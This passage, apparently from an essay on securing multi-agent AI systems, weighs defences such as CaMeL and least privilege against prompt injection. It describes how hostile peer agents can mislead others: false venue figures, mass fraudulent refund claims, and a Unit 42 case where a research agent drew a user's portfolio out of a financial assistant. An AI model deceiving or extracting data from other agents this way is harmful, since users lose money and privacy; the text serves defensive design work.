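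In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL's design after two and a half years with little progress towards a robust solution. Willison later welcomed a set of design patterns from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that work on a similar principle. These patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, which makes it more secure but somewhat less useful.

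That trade may be harder to accept when agents talk to each other. The AgentDojo attacks came through tool outputs, not from a peer in conversation. A remote agent often has to ask a question nobody anticipated, such as whether the guest would accept a room on another floor. A program written before the conversation may have no step for that question. If the first model rewrites the program after reading the peer's message, the peer can influence the choice of actions again. Returning unexpected questions to the user is safer but causes more interruptions.

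### False information and harm within the rules

Checks on identity and permission don't show whether a peer's statement is true. The hostile fact-checker can have a valid card and token, and permission to return a report, and still report that a venue holds 710 people when it holds 170. The writer then has permission to put that number in the draft. CaMeL would not stop this either. Aktagon notes that the attacks that still succeed against CaMeL in some tests change only the text an agent produces, without redirecting data or actions, and that CaMeL was never designed to prevent such attacks.

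Catching the false number requires independent evidence, such as the venue's own records. Boots's trusted software could check claims because the experiment included reliable records to compare them with. Outside an experiment, the peer may be the only source, which is often why the agent asked it.

A hostile peer can also do harm without asking for anything forbidden. Suppose it persuades the refund agent that 1,000 orders of $149 each arrived damaged. Each refund matches the price of its order and has a valid signature, but together they cost $149,000. The maximum number of uses in the IETF draft would limit this loss. A cap of 20 refunds a day would hold it to $2,980 a day, but would delay refunds to honest customers whenever more than 20 orders were really damaged.

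Disclosure is harder to limit in this way. In Unit 42's first demonstration, the financial assistant was allowed to message the research assistant, so a rule that checks only the tool's name would have allowed the messages that revealed the user's portfolio. Least privilege should therefore cover information as well as actions. If the software had started the news request in a new context window without the portfolio, the research assistant could not have extracted it, however persuasive its questions were.

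This works only for information the task doesn't need. The Lisbon hotel can't make the booking without the guest's name and dates. Once it has them, no check on the user's side controls what it does with them.
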